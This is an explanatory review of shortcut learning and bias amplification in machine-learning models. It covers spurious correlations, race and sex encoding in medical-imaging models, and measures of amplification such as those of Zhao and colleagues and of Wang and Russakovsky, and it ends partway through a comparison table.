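# Shortcut learning on group identity: why models use demographic cues and exaggerate stereotypes beyond their data

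## What a shortcut is, and how group membership can become one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is about. For example, a model meant to recognise cows may respond to grass. When the data concern people, group membership can become a shortcut, because gender, race or age often correlates with the answer, and a face, a voice or a first name tends to reveal the person's group. A model that relies on such a correlation may link group and answer more strongly than its training data did, which researchers call bias amplification. Stereotype exaggeration is related but separate. It occurs when a model's outputs link group and answer more strongly than an outside benchmark does, such as labour statistics, which can differ considerably from the training data.

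### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes observations about a case and returns a guess about something unknown. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, writes the observations as X, the unknown answer as Y and the guess as f(X). These observations are called features. For a loan applicant, they might be income and credit history. For a photograph, they are pixel values, from which a neural network computes further features, such as textures and outlines.

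Developers train the function f on examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer, or label. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as f's guess gets further from the label. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside f to reduce the average loss across the examples.

A classifier usually outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, and the score is the true probability, a threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest errors.

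Nothing in this procedure separates a cause from a correlate. The loss compares guesses with labels, so a feature earns its place by how much it improves the guesses, for whatever reason it does so. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe error-minimising machines as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data", and they give an example small enough to work by hand. A cause X₁ varies at random with variance σ². The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise of the same variance. A consequence X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The least-squares predictor of Y from the other two is

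$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

With σ² = 10, the cause, X₁, gets a weight of about 0.09 and the consequence, X₂, gets about 0.91. These weights fit the data best because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. But if something outside the system sets X₂ to a million, the prediction jumps to roughly 909,000 while Y stays the same. The rule "guess X₁" would be unaffected, but the model didn't learn it because it had a larger error on the training data.

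More data of the same kind would not help here. An experimenter tests whether one thing causes another by changing the first and watching the second, but a training set is a fixed record in which nobody changes anything. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, add that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Methods for inferring causes from observational data exist, but leading models rarely use them, partly because the problem is so hard and partly because plain correlation keeps working.

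### The definition, and a cow on a beach

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Most benchmarks test a model only on new examples from the same source. Some of the rules that fit the training data fail even this test. Of the rules that pass, only some keep working on systematically different data, and the rule the developers intended should be one of these.

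Their demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A small, fully connected network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. No test on pictures with the original layout could have shown which rule the network had learned.

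A common example from outside the laboratory is an image tagger that recognizes a cow in a pasture but not on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial tagging service on three photographs. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, its five most confident tags included water and beach but no animal, and for another, the closest tag to "cow" was "mammal". Arjovsky and colleagues described, as a thought experiment, a classifier that confuses cows with camels because of green and sandy backgrounds. Writers sometimes cite it as if someone had built it.

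Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues provide firmer evidence from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from cameras it had trained on and 41% from new cameras in the same region, where the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20% respectively, so the surroundings caused many of them. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, and lighting or camera angle may explain part of that increase.

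Larger training sets have not eliminated the problem. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are widely used models trained on huge collections of captioned images. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran them on Waterbirds, a test with images of water birds and land birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Without further training, the models were right 72 to 75% of the time on average, but only 51% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, which is about as good as random guessing. Accuracy on the worst combination is called worst-group accuracy, and it is often more informative than the average. CLIP's accuracy also drops markedly for animals in unusual settings, such as polar bears on grass, in CounterAnimal, a collection of real photographs that *SwordBench* (2026) uses as one of its tests.

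Chat models that accept images make similar mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading pictures, including one of a person who is carrying ski poles but walking. All 15 models they tested scored below 41%, the score expected from random guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose the pictures from GPT-4o's errors and kept only the kinds that misled at least one of three leading models.

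A fairer design makes the cue point to the right answer exactly half the time. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) did this with rendered scenes and questions about their three-dimensional layout, such as whether a cube in the foreground would fit through a gap farther back that looks narrower in the image. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the flat appearance of the image pointed to the right answer. The range was 7 to 29 points after excluding two kinds of question whose misleading versions were harder for other reasons. Dan warns that such a gap does not by itself prove that a model relies on the cue. In randomly arranged scenes, though, the cue agreed with the truth 82 to 99% of the time for four of the five relations tested, so a model that relied on it would usually be right, which would make the shortcut hard to notice.

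### When the cue is a person's group

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A model that uses gender or race as a shortcut works the same way. It identifies the person's group, then gives the answer that is usual for that group.

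In this literature, a group is a demographic category that someone assigns to a person, such as a gender, a race or an age band. A group cue is anything in the input from which a model can identify the group, whether explicit, like the pronoun "she", or implicit, like a face. A stereotype is a widely shared generalisation that ties a group to a role, trait or activity, such as the belief that nurses are women. It may match a real statistical difference, overstate it, or have no basis at all. A correlation in a dataset describes only how often things occur together, and may not match anyone's beliefs.

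A model can still use group membership as a cue after the group label is removed. Geirhos and colleagues describe how a hiring tool developed by Amazon learned from past human decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Photographs seldom come with a group label to remove. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the group information is in the pixels, mixed with the activity the model is supposed to recognise.

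The demographic labels in these studies are rough. Annotators, not the people pictured, usually assigned gender and race by eye, and most studies treat gender as having two values and race as a short list of separate categories. "Woman" in a result therefore usually means a person whom an annotator took for a woman. The results don't cover people who fit neither gender category, and the annotators' expectations may affect the labels. If an annotator labels a blurred figure a woman because the figure stands in a kitchen, the label already contains the correlation under study.

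Researchers can also disagree about which correlations are faults. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and identified four reasons researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. These criteria mostly agree in the case of cows and grass, but they can give different answers when the correlation involves people. A rule that guesses someone's occupation from their gender might work well on new data from the same country, and so not count as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but still harm everyone it gets wrong.

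### Eighty photographs

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that has to decide whether the person in a photograph is painting. The training set has 80 photographs, half of women and half of men. A crude shortcut would be to label all the women as painting and all the men as not painting.

| | Painting | Not painting | Share painting in the data | Share the rule labels as painting | Correct guesses |
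|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (40) | 30 | 10 | 75% | 100% | 30 |
| Men (40) | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0% | 30 |

The rule is right for 60 of the 80 photographs, or 75%, whereas giving the same answer every time would be right for 40. Gender is therefore well worth using if only the number of errors matters.

Suppose a classifier could detect only a person's gender. Its best score for painting would be 0.75 for every woman, because 30 of the 40 women in the photographs are painting, and 0.25 for every man, because 10 of the 40 men are. These scores match the data exactly. The exaggeration comes from the 0.5 threshold, which labels all 40 women as painting and none of the men. The difference between the groups grows from 50 percentage points in the photographs to 100 in the predictions.

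Some ordinary checks would miss this. The rule labels 40 people as painting, which matches the true number, and it is equally accurate for women and men. But all 20 errors fall on the exception cases, the photographs that run against the correlation. The rule mislabels all 10 women who are not painting and all 10 men who are, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. It would again score 75% on new photographs with the same proportions, but 50% if half of each group were painting and 25% if the proportions were reversed. This pattern makes it a shortcut by the definition in Geirhos and colleagues.

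Real classifiers use more than gender, so suppose the presence or absence of a brush and easel is clear in half the photographs of each kind, and the model relies on gender in the rest. Of the 40 women, it correctly labels 15 as painting and 5 as not painting from what is visible, then labels the remaining 20 as painting because they are women. It therefore labels 35 of the 40 women (87.5%) as painting, compared with 12.5% of the men. Accuracy also rises to 87.5%, but the model still overstates the difference between women and men, predicting a gap of 75 percentage points when the true gap is 50. A model that makes no errors amplifies nothing, as Wang and Russakovsky note, but any lower accuracy leaves room for overstatement.

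Someone given a finished classifier sees only its outputs and has to infer three things from them. The first is whether the model uses the group cue or merely contains information about gender that doesn't affect its answers. If its predictions differ between women and men, the second is whether they differ by more than the training data did. If they do, the third is whether the most accurate guess would also show this larger difference when the evidence is weak, or whether training pushed the model towards gender even when the brush was visible.

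## Holding information about a group versus using it: medical scans

A neural network can accurately predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. This does not prove that diagnostic models use race, although some researchers have concluded that it does. A scan can reveal a patient's group, and a model trained to detect disease can encode the group in its internal features, without the group affecting the model's diagnoses. Whether the scan reveals the group, whether the model encodes it, and whether the diagnoses depend on it therefore need separate tests.

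| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The scan reveals the group | Train a separate model to predict the group from scans | Whether a disease model picks up the same information |
| A disease model encodes the group | Freeze the disease model and train a small predictor, called a probe, on its features | Whether the diagnosis draws on that information |
| The diagnosis depends on the group | Change the training data, the features or the input, and see whether diagnoses or errors change | Whether the dependence is improper |

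### Predicting race from a scan

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. They reached 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms.

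The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race, and none accounted for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference, and the networks usually did nearly as well with only a ninth of the image. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

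All of these networks were trained to predict race, so their success shows that scans contain information about race, not that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities between racial groups. They still conclude that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, because earlier studies had found that diagnostic models make more errors for some groups. But models may be able to detect race and also make more errors for some groups without the first causing the second.

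A race predictor may not detect anything specific to race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 and age to within about nine years, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then varied how strongly race was correlated with sex or age in the data. In one setting, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. As the imbalance increased, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85, about as high as for age or sex. If every White patient is a man and every other patient is a woman, a network can label race by detecting sex alone. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of age and sex, which stayed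 between 0.80 and 0.84.

This explanation does not carry over easily to chest X-rays, where the characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues checked accounted for so little. But they could check only characteristics that hospitals had recorded, and the images may show others. Until someone identifies the source, "the model encodes race" could mean that it encodes a mixture of traits and illnesses that are more common in some racial groups than in others, and a diagnosis ought to take some of these into account.

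### Why a successful probe is not enough

In a diagnostic network, a series of layers turns the scan into numerical features, and a final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give a disease score. A probe keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the final layer with a new one trained to predict the patient's demographic group.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate the difficulty with coloured shapes. Suppose a network describes each shape by two features, x₁ and x₂. Shapes are blue when x₁ + x₂ is positive and orange otherwise, and they are circles when x₁ − x₂ is positive and crosses otherwise. A colour classifier needs both features, so a probe can recover the shape perfectly from them, even though shape plays no part in the colour score. Glocker and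 colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. It will flag any model that uses the group, along with an unknown number of models that do not.

A model can encode a patient's sex and race without training on medical data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, probed six general-purpose networks, four of them trained only on everyday images. The probes predicted sex from chest X-rays with an average AUC of 0.94 and distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.90. The four everyday-image networks could not have learned to represent race from a correlation between race and disease. Features that described images in general also happened to capture differences between these groups.

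### Encoding and unequal errors

If models do use group information, those that encode more of it might treat groups less equally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each model they measured the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease in people who have it. Gaps between the oldest and youngest adults were as large as 30 percentage points.

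Models with stronger encoding had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether a scan is free of disease, 0.71 for race in models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung. The researchers take this as a sign that the models use demographic shortcuts. Shortcuts would explain the correlation, but a training method that reduces encoding may also change a model's errors in other ways, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

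Unequal errors also have causes outside the model. Glocker and colleagues tested a model that identifies scans showing no disease. At the threshold they used, it wrongly cleared 20% of all patients who had a finding and 23% of Black patients who had one. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, the figure for Black patients fell to 20%. On data from a second hospital, it fell from 25% to 21%. A model trained at the other hospital produced similar gaps on the original test sets, which also suggests that the gaps came from the mix of test patients rather than from something the model had learned.

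The same resampling did not narrow the gap for pleural effusion. The model detected 77% of cases in White patients and 71% in Black patients before resampling, and 78% and 72% after it. Something else must explain the gap, and neither a probe nor a table of error rates can show whether the cause is the model's use of race.

### Changing how much a model encodes

A direct test is to change how much group information a model encodes and see whether its diagnoses change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by giving a pleural effusion model a second final layer that predicted the patient's age from the same features. During training, this layer could make the shared features encode age more strongly or, with the direction of its updates reversed, less strongly. The researchers trained 125 versions at 25 settings,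 measured how strongly each encoded age, and checked whether its error rates varied with age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age less should have more equal error rates across ages.

The researchers repeated the experiment on three versions of the data. In the original, patients with an effusion were on average three years older than those without, and models that encoded age more strongly had somewhat less equal errors (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.22). When the researchers dropped patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, the magnitude rose to 0.67. When they instead dropped patients to make the ages match, the relationship disappeared.

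They also compared models that encoded age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% for models trained on the biased data. The features held nearly the same amount of age information in both cases, so measuring it could not have identified the unfair models.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to race in models that detect an enlarged heart, and found a clear relationship between how strongly the models encoded race and how unequal their errors were (0.47). Some versions that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so any use the original made of race had not improved its accuracy.

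Their third case was acne, in a model that names skin conditions from photographs. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older people. Despite these warning signs of a shortcut, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no consistent effect on the errors. Brown and colleagues conclude that the main cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in acne looking different on older skin or in the quality of the labels. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was 0.18, just short of statistical significance, while a correlation of 0.22 in the original effusion data was counted as evidence of a shortcut. The test does not measure how strong a shortcut is, so a weak one could explain both results.

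### Training on deliberately imbalanced data

Another way to test dependence is to build a correlation into the training data and see whether the model adopts it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues did this with brain MRI scans in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025). They confirmed that networks can predict sex and race from the scans. They then trained Alzheimer's classifiers on data in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy participants were of the other, and tested them on scans with the reverse pattern. These classifiers were markedly less accurate than classifiers whose training and test sets had similar proportions, mainly for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training.

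The drop alone does not prove that the classifiers used sex. In a follow-up experiment, the training set had 459 scans of men with Alzheimer's disease but only 8 scans, from two patients, of women with it. A classifier could fail on women with the disease because it uses being female as a sign of health, or because its training data included so few of them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the brain regions that influenced each model. In the sex experiments, the regions that gained influence under imbalanced training overlapped considerably with those that mattered for predicting sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. For race, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.08, and accuracy fell less. The race experiment was also a weaker test, because the main dataset had only 85 Black participants and did not allow such a severe imbalance.

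The follow-up, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), also included chest X-rays. One training set had 4,975 images of women with pleural effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. The model trained on this set had a worst-group accuracy of about 26% on a balanced test set, and a model trained on balanced data did substantially better. A probe predicted sex almost equally well from the two models' features, with an AUC of 0.92 for the biased model and 0.91 for the balanced one. With a different network design the difference was larger, 0.88 against 0.76, but the balanced model still encoded a good deal about sex.

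After a model is trained, researchers can also suppress parts of the image or of the model's features. The follow-up study suppressed the regions it had linked to the group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for a model that judged hair colour from photographs of faces, but only from 26% to 30% for pleural effusion, probably because signs of sex are spread across the whole chest. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by finding separate patterns of regions for different subsets of images. Suppressing the group-related regions while amplifying the disease-related ones generally made performance more equal.

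These experiments show that diagnostic networks will use sex when it strongly predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Sex is rarely so predictive in ordinary hospital data, so the results for race and age in Brown and colleagues are better evidence of how networks trained on such data behave.

### Removing the group from the features

Kim and colleagues tested many attributes using the features that their six networks produced for 230,697 chest X-rays. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, retrained the final layer to detect each of ten findings, and measured how far the detection AUC fell. Removing sex, the most strongly encoded attribute, lowered detection AUC by less than 0.001, and removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features (an AUC of 0.77), but removing it lowered detection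 AUC by 0.018, the most of any attribute. The best predictor of these losses was how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in the data, which explained about half of their variation.

Removing race also barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. The researchers suggest that the difference reflects how often findings occur and how they look in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups.

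These small losses do not rule out the use of race or sex, because the method seems better at detecting use than at excluding it. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so most of the information survived in a form that a more complex classifier could use. Retraining the final layer also hides any reliance on race or sex that other features can replace. When Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues removed the feature direction that encoded sex from their deliberately biased models, performance did not change, although those models almost certainly relied on sex.

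*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three radiologists with CheXzero on 666 X-rays. CheXzero is a foundation model, a large general model usable for many tasks, and it learned from X-rays and their accompanying reports, without disease labels. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis gaps between groups were considerably larger. On 480 other X-rays, a probe on CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than guessing. The radiologists were also much worse than the probe at judging age.

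The researchers suggest that this encoding might drive the larger gaps, but they did not test this by changing the encoding. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists received no training in guessing race or age. The researchers also tried naming the patient's group in the text prompt, which narrowed the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia. When Kim and colleagues applied their subtraction test to CheXzero, removing race lowered its AUC by 0.0013, while the AUC gap between racial groups was 0.059. The model does have larger gaps, but nobody has shown that its ability to recognise race causes them.

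### When age is a legitimate clue

A model that reads medical scans can have good reason to use a patient's age, because many diseases are more common in older people, and a doctor who ignored age would make worse diagnoses. For race, it is reasonable to start by assuming that any dependence is a fault. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social category whose correlations with disease are unlikely to hold everywhere.

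Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have an effusion, and that a faint shadow is three times as likely to appear in patients who have one. A younger patient with the shadow then has a 25% chance of having an effusion, and an older patient has a 56% chance. A model that gives these two scores to identical shadows is using age correctly. If the shadow is distinct and 100 times as likely to appear in patients with an effusion, the chances become 92% and 98%, so age makes little difference.

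A model may give age too much weight and lower a younger patient's score even when the shadow is distinct. Brown and colleagues call this stereotyping, because the attribute displaces more direct clinical evidence. A model may also give age a weight that was right where it was trained but is wrong at a new hospital. If only 10% of older patients at the new hospital have an effusion, the faint shadow should score 25% for everyone, so the model's 56% for older patients is too high.

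Brown and colleagues propose a practical definition in which using an attribute is a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides what counts as considerable. This allows for legitimate uses of age, but whether a use counts as a shortcut depends on which patients the user measures performance on. In the study's biased dataset, the exaggerated age difference raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901 because age had become more informative. A shortcut can look like a useful clue on such data, so performance needs to be measured on patients like those the model will serve.

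Their measure of fairness is also hard to apply to age, because it requires a model to miss the same share of cases at every age, and a model that scores faint shadows correctly in the example above will miss more cases among the young. Forcing equal error rates also has a drawback. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models with smaller underdiagnosis gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning that a given score was less likely to mean the same risk in both age groups. They suggest instead that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. That is a better standard for age, but it is difficult to apply because the size of the effect must be known first. Comparing scores with actual disease rates among patients of different ages whose scans look alike would at least show whether a model gives age too much weight.

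### Is encoding harmless?

Much of this evidence supports the view that encoding is harmless in itself. Networks that were never trained on X-rays encode sex and race, and models trained on balanced data encode sex about as strongly as biased ones in most of the comparisons. Sex and age affect the size and shape of the organs in a scan, so a model that represents anatomy well will almost inevitably encode them. On this view, auditors should examine a model's decisions about patients and ignore what a probe can extract from it.

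Encoding group information can still be a concern because it makes a shortcut available, even if the model is not using it yet. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, models trained on balanced and biased data encoded similar amounts of age information, but it was harmful only in those trained on biased data. A hospital that retrains only the final layer of a model on its own patients could therefore make harmless information harmful. Brown and colleagues add that encoded group information can be misused even where no shortcut exists.

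The most direct evidence that encoding matters comes from testing models at hospitals other than the one where they were trained. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that several training methods could nearly close the underdiagnosis gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was positive but weak. One model was equally likely to miss disease in women and men at its original hospital, but at another hospital its errors rose much more for women, creating a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

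The researchers then asked which model a developer should choose with data from only one hospital. In 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model that encoded the least about the group gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They considered only models with satisfactory overall accuracy, so the advantage did not come from picking models that had learned little overall. The training methods that produced low encoding, rather than the low encoding itself, may still explain part of the advantage.

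That is a good reason for a developer choosing between equally accurate models to prefer the one that encodes less about race or sex. It is a weaker reason for age, because removing information about age may also remove a legitimate clue.

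## Measuring whether a model exceeds its data: the cooking photographs

A model can use a person's group without exaggerating the differences between groups, if its predictions differ between groups by as much as the true answers do. To test for exaggeration, researchers compare how often each group appears with each answer in the training labels and in the model's predictions. The result can depend heavily on which counts they compare and where the threshold is set.

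### Who is cooking

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) proposed the measure that most later work builds on or criticises. They used two collections of photographs. The first, imSitu, labels each photograph with a verb for the activity it shows, such as cooking, and with the people and things that fill certain roles, including the agent who does the cooking. The researchers dropped verbs that do not usually describe people, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 photographs. The second, COCO, labels everyday objects but not gender. The researchers took gender from the captions, discarded photographs whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people.

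Their model was a structured predictor, which chooses several linked outputs together. For imSitu, it scores each activity and each pairing of an activity with something that fills a role, such as "cooking, with a woman as the agent", and returns the combination with the highest total. This helps when part of a picture is unclear. If the activity is probably cooking, the model can infer that an indistinct utensil is probably a spatula, and likewise that an indistinct cook is probably a woman. It therefore predicts gender as well as the activity, unlike the painting classifier described earlier.

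For an output *o*, such as cooking, and a group *g*, the bias score is the group's share of the cases:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

Here *c* counts how often the two occur together. In the training labels, women were the agents in about 67% of cooking photographs and men in 33%. In the model's predictions for new photographs, the shares were 84% and 16%. The paper's abstract reports this as a rise from 33% to 68%, but those figures are the gaps between women's and men's shares. The 33% is easy to misread as the men's share, because both the gap and the men's share are about one third when women's share is two thirds.

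To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues took every pairing in which a group's training share, b\*, was above an equal share (one half, for two groups). They added up the changes from b\* to the share in the predictions, b̃, and divided by the number of outputs:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

On the test photographs, this mean amplification was about four percentage points (0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO). On a separate set of imSitu photographs used during development, it was 0.050 overall and 0.072 for verbs in which one gender had at least 70% of the training cases. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. But only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification, and the 17-point shift for cooking was more than three times the average. The model also named both the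 right verb and the right noun for a role only about 24% of the time, so many of its predictions could have been guesses.

### Forcing the predictions to match

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy they called corpus-level constraints. For each activity, men's share of the predicted agents had to fall within five percentage points of their share in training. This rule applies to a whole set of predictions, so the method needs a large batch of them. It first labels each photograph separately and checks the shares. If too few of the predicted cooks are men, for example, it adds a small bonus to the score for "man cooking" and a penalty to the score for "woman cooking", then labels every photograph again. It repeats this up to 100 times. The first labels to change are those where the model's scores for the two genders were closest.

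The constraints cut mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 on imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 on COCO, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on both. But they often missed their target. The predicted share of men among cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, below the required 28%, and 102 of the 212 verbs were still outside the permitted range, down from 149. The method also assumes that new photographs have the same gender shares as the training set. If half the cooks in a new collection were men, the constraints would push the predictions towards the training set's share of one third.

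The remedy did less well on a newer network. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) found that the constraints raised mean amplification on COCO from −0.006 to 0.038. The starting value means that, by the 2017 measure, this network had no overall amplification on COCO to remove. On imSitu, the constraints lowered mean amplification from 0.025 to −0.014, but average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 67 to 55.

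### Three faults in the first measure

Wang and Russakovsky identified three faults in the measure itself. First, it counts only groups with more than an equal share of the cases, so it can miss exaggeration elsewhere. They give an example with three groups:

| Group | People | Doing the task | Model labels as doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

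The model exaggerated the low rate in group 2 and the high rate in group 3. The measured amplification is still zero, because only group 1 has more than a third of the 70 people doing the task, and its share is 40 out of 70 both before and after.

Second, the measure does not account for group size. Suppose 30 of 90 people in one group do a task, and 20 of 30 people in another. Members of the smaller group are twice as likely to do it, but 60% of the people who do it are in the larger group, so the measure treats the task as typical of the larger group. A model that labels everybody in the smaller group as doing the task and nobody in the larger one exaggerates the real pattern as much as possible. Yet it scores −0.6, which is supposed to indicate a large reduction in bias.

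COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven photographs, so the measure links ovens with men, even though a photograph of a woman is more likely to include an oven than one of a man. The model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, but the measure recorded this as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

The third fault is that the measure does not distinguish errors in predicting activity from errors in predicting gender. In the example of 80 photographs, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. One model might identify everyone's gender correctly but use it to guess the activity, labeling all the women and none of the men as painting. Another might identify every painter correctly but use the activity to guess gender, labeling all the painters as women. Both models predict 40 painting women and no painting men, so the measure gives 0.25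 for each.

### Separating the two directions

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, directional bias amplification, gives a separate number for each direction. It goes through every pairing of a group *a* with a task *t* and averages the changes, reversing the sign where the group does the task less often than chance would predict:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\right]$$

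The indicator *y* is 1 if the group and the task occur together in the training data more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. This corrects for the size of the group. The change Δ depends on the direction, and a hat marks a prediction:

$$\Delta_{at}=\begin{cases}P(\hat t\mid a)-P(t\mid a) & \text{group influences task}\\[2pt] P(\hat a\mid t)-P(a\mid t) & \text{task influences group}\end{cases}$$

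Both probabilities are conditioned on the true label, so an error in one prediction cannot be mistaken for an error in the other.

In the 80 photographs, the rule that uses only gender raises the painting rate for women from 0.75 to 1, a change of 0.25. It lowers the rate for men from 0.25 to 0, which also counts as 0.25 because men paint less than chance would predict, so the average is 0.25. The table compares both measures for several possible classifiers. All except the one in the fifth row identify gender correctly.

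| Classifier | Women labelled as painting | Men labelled as painting | 2017 measure | Gender to activity | Activity to gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender alone | 40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uses gender only when brush and easel are unclear | 35 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Labels all women as painting, correct for men | 40 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Correct for women, labels no men as painting | 30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
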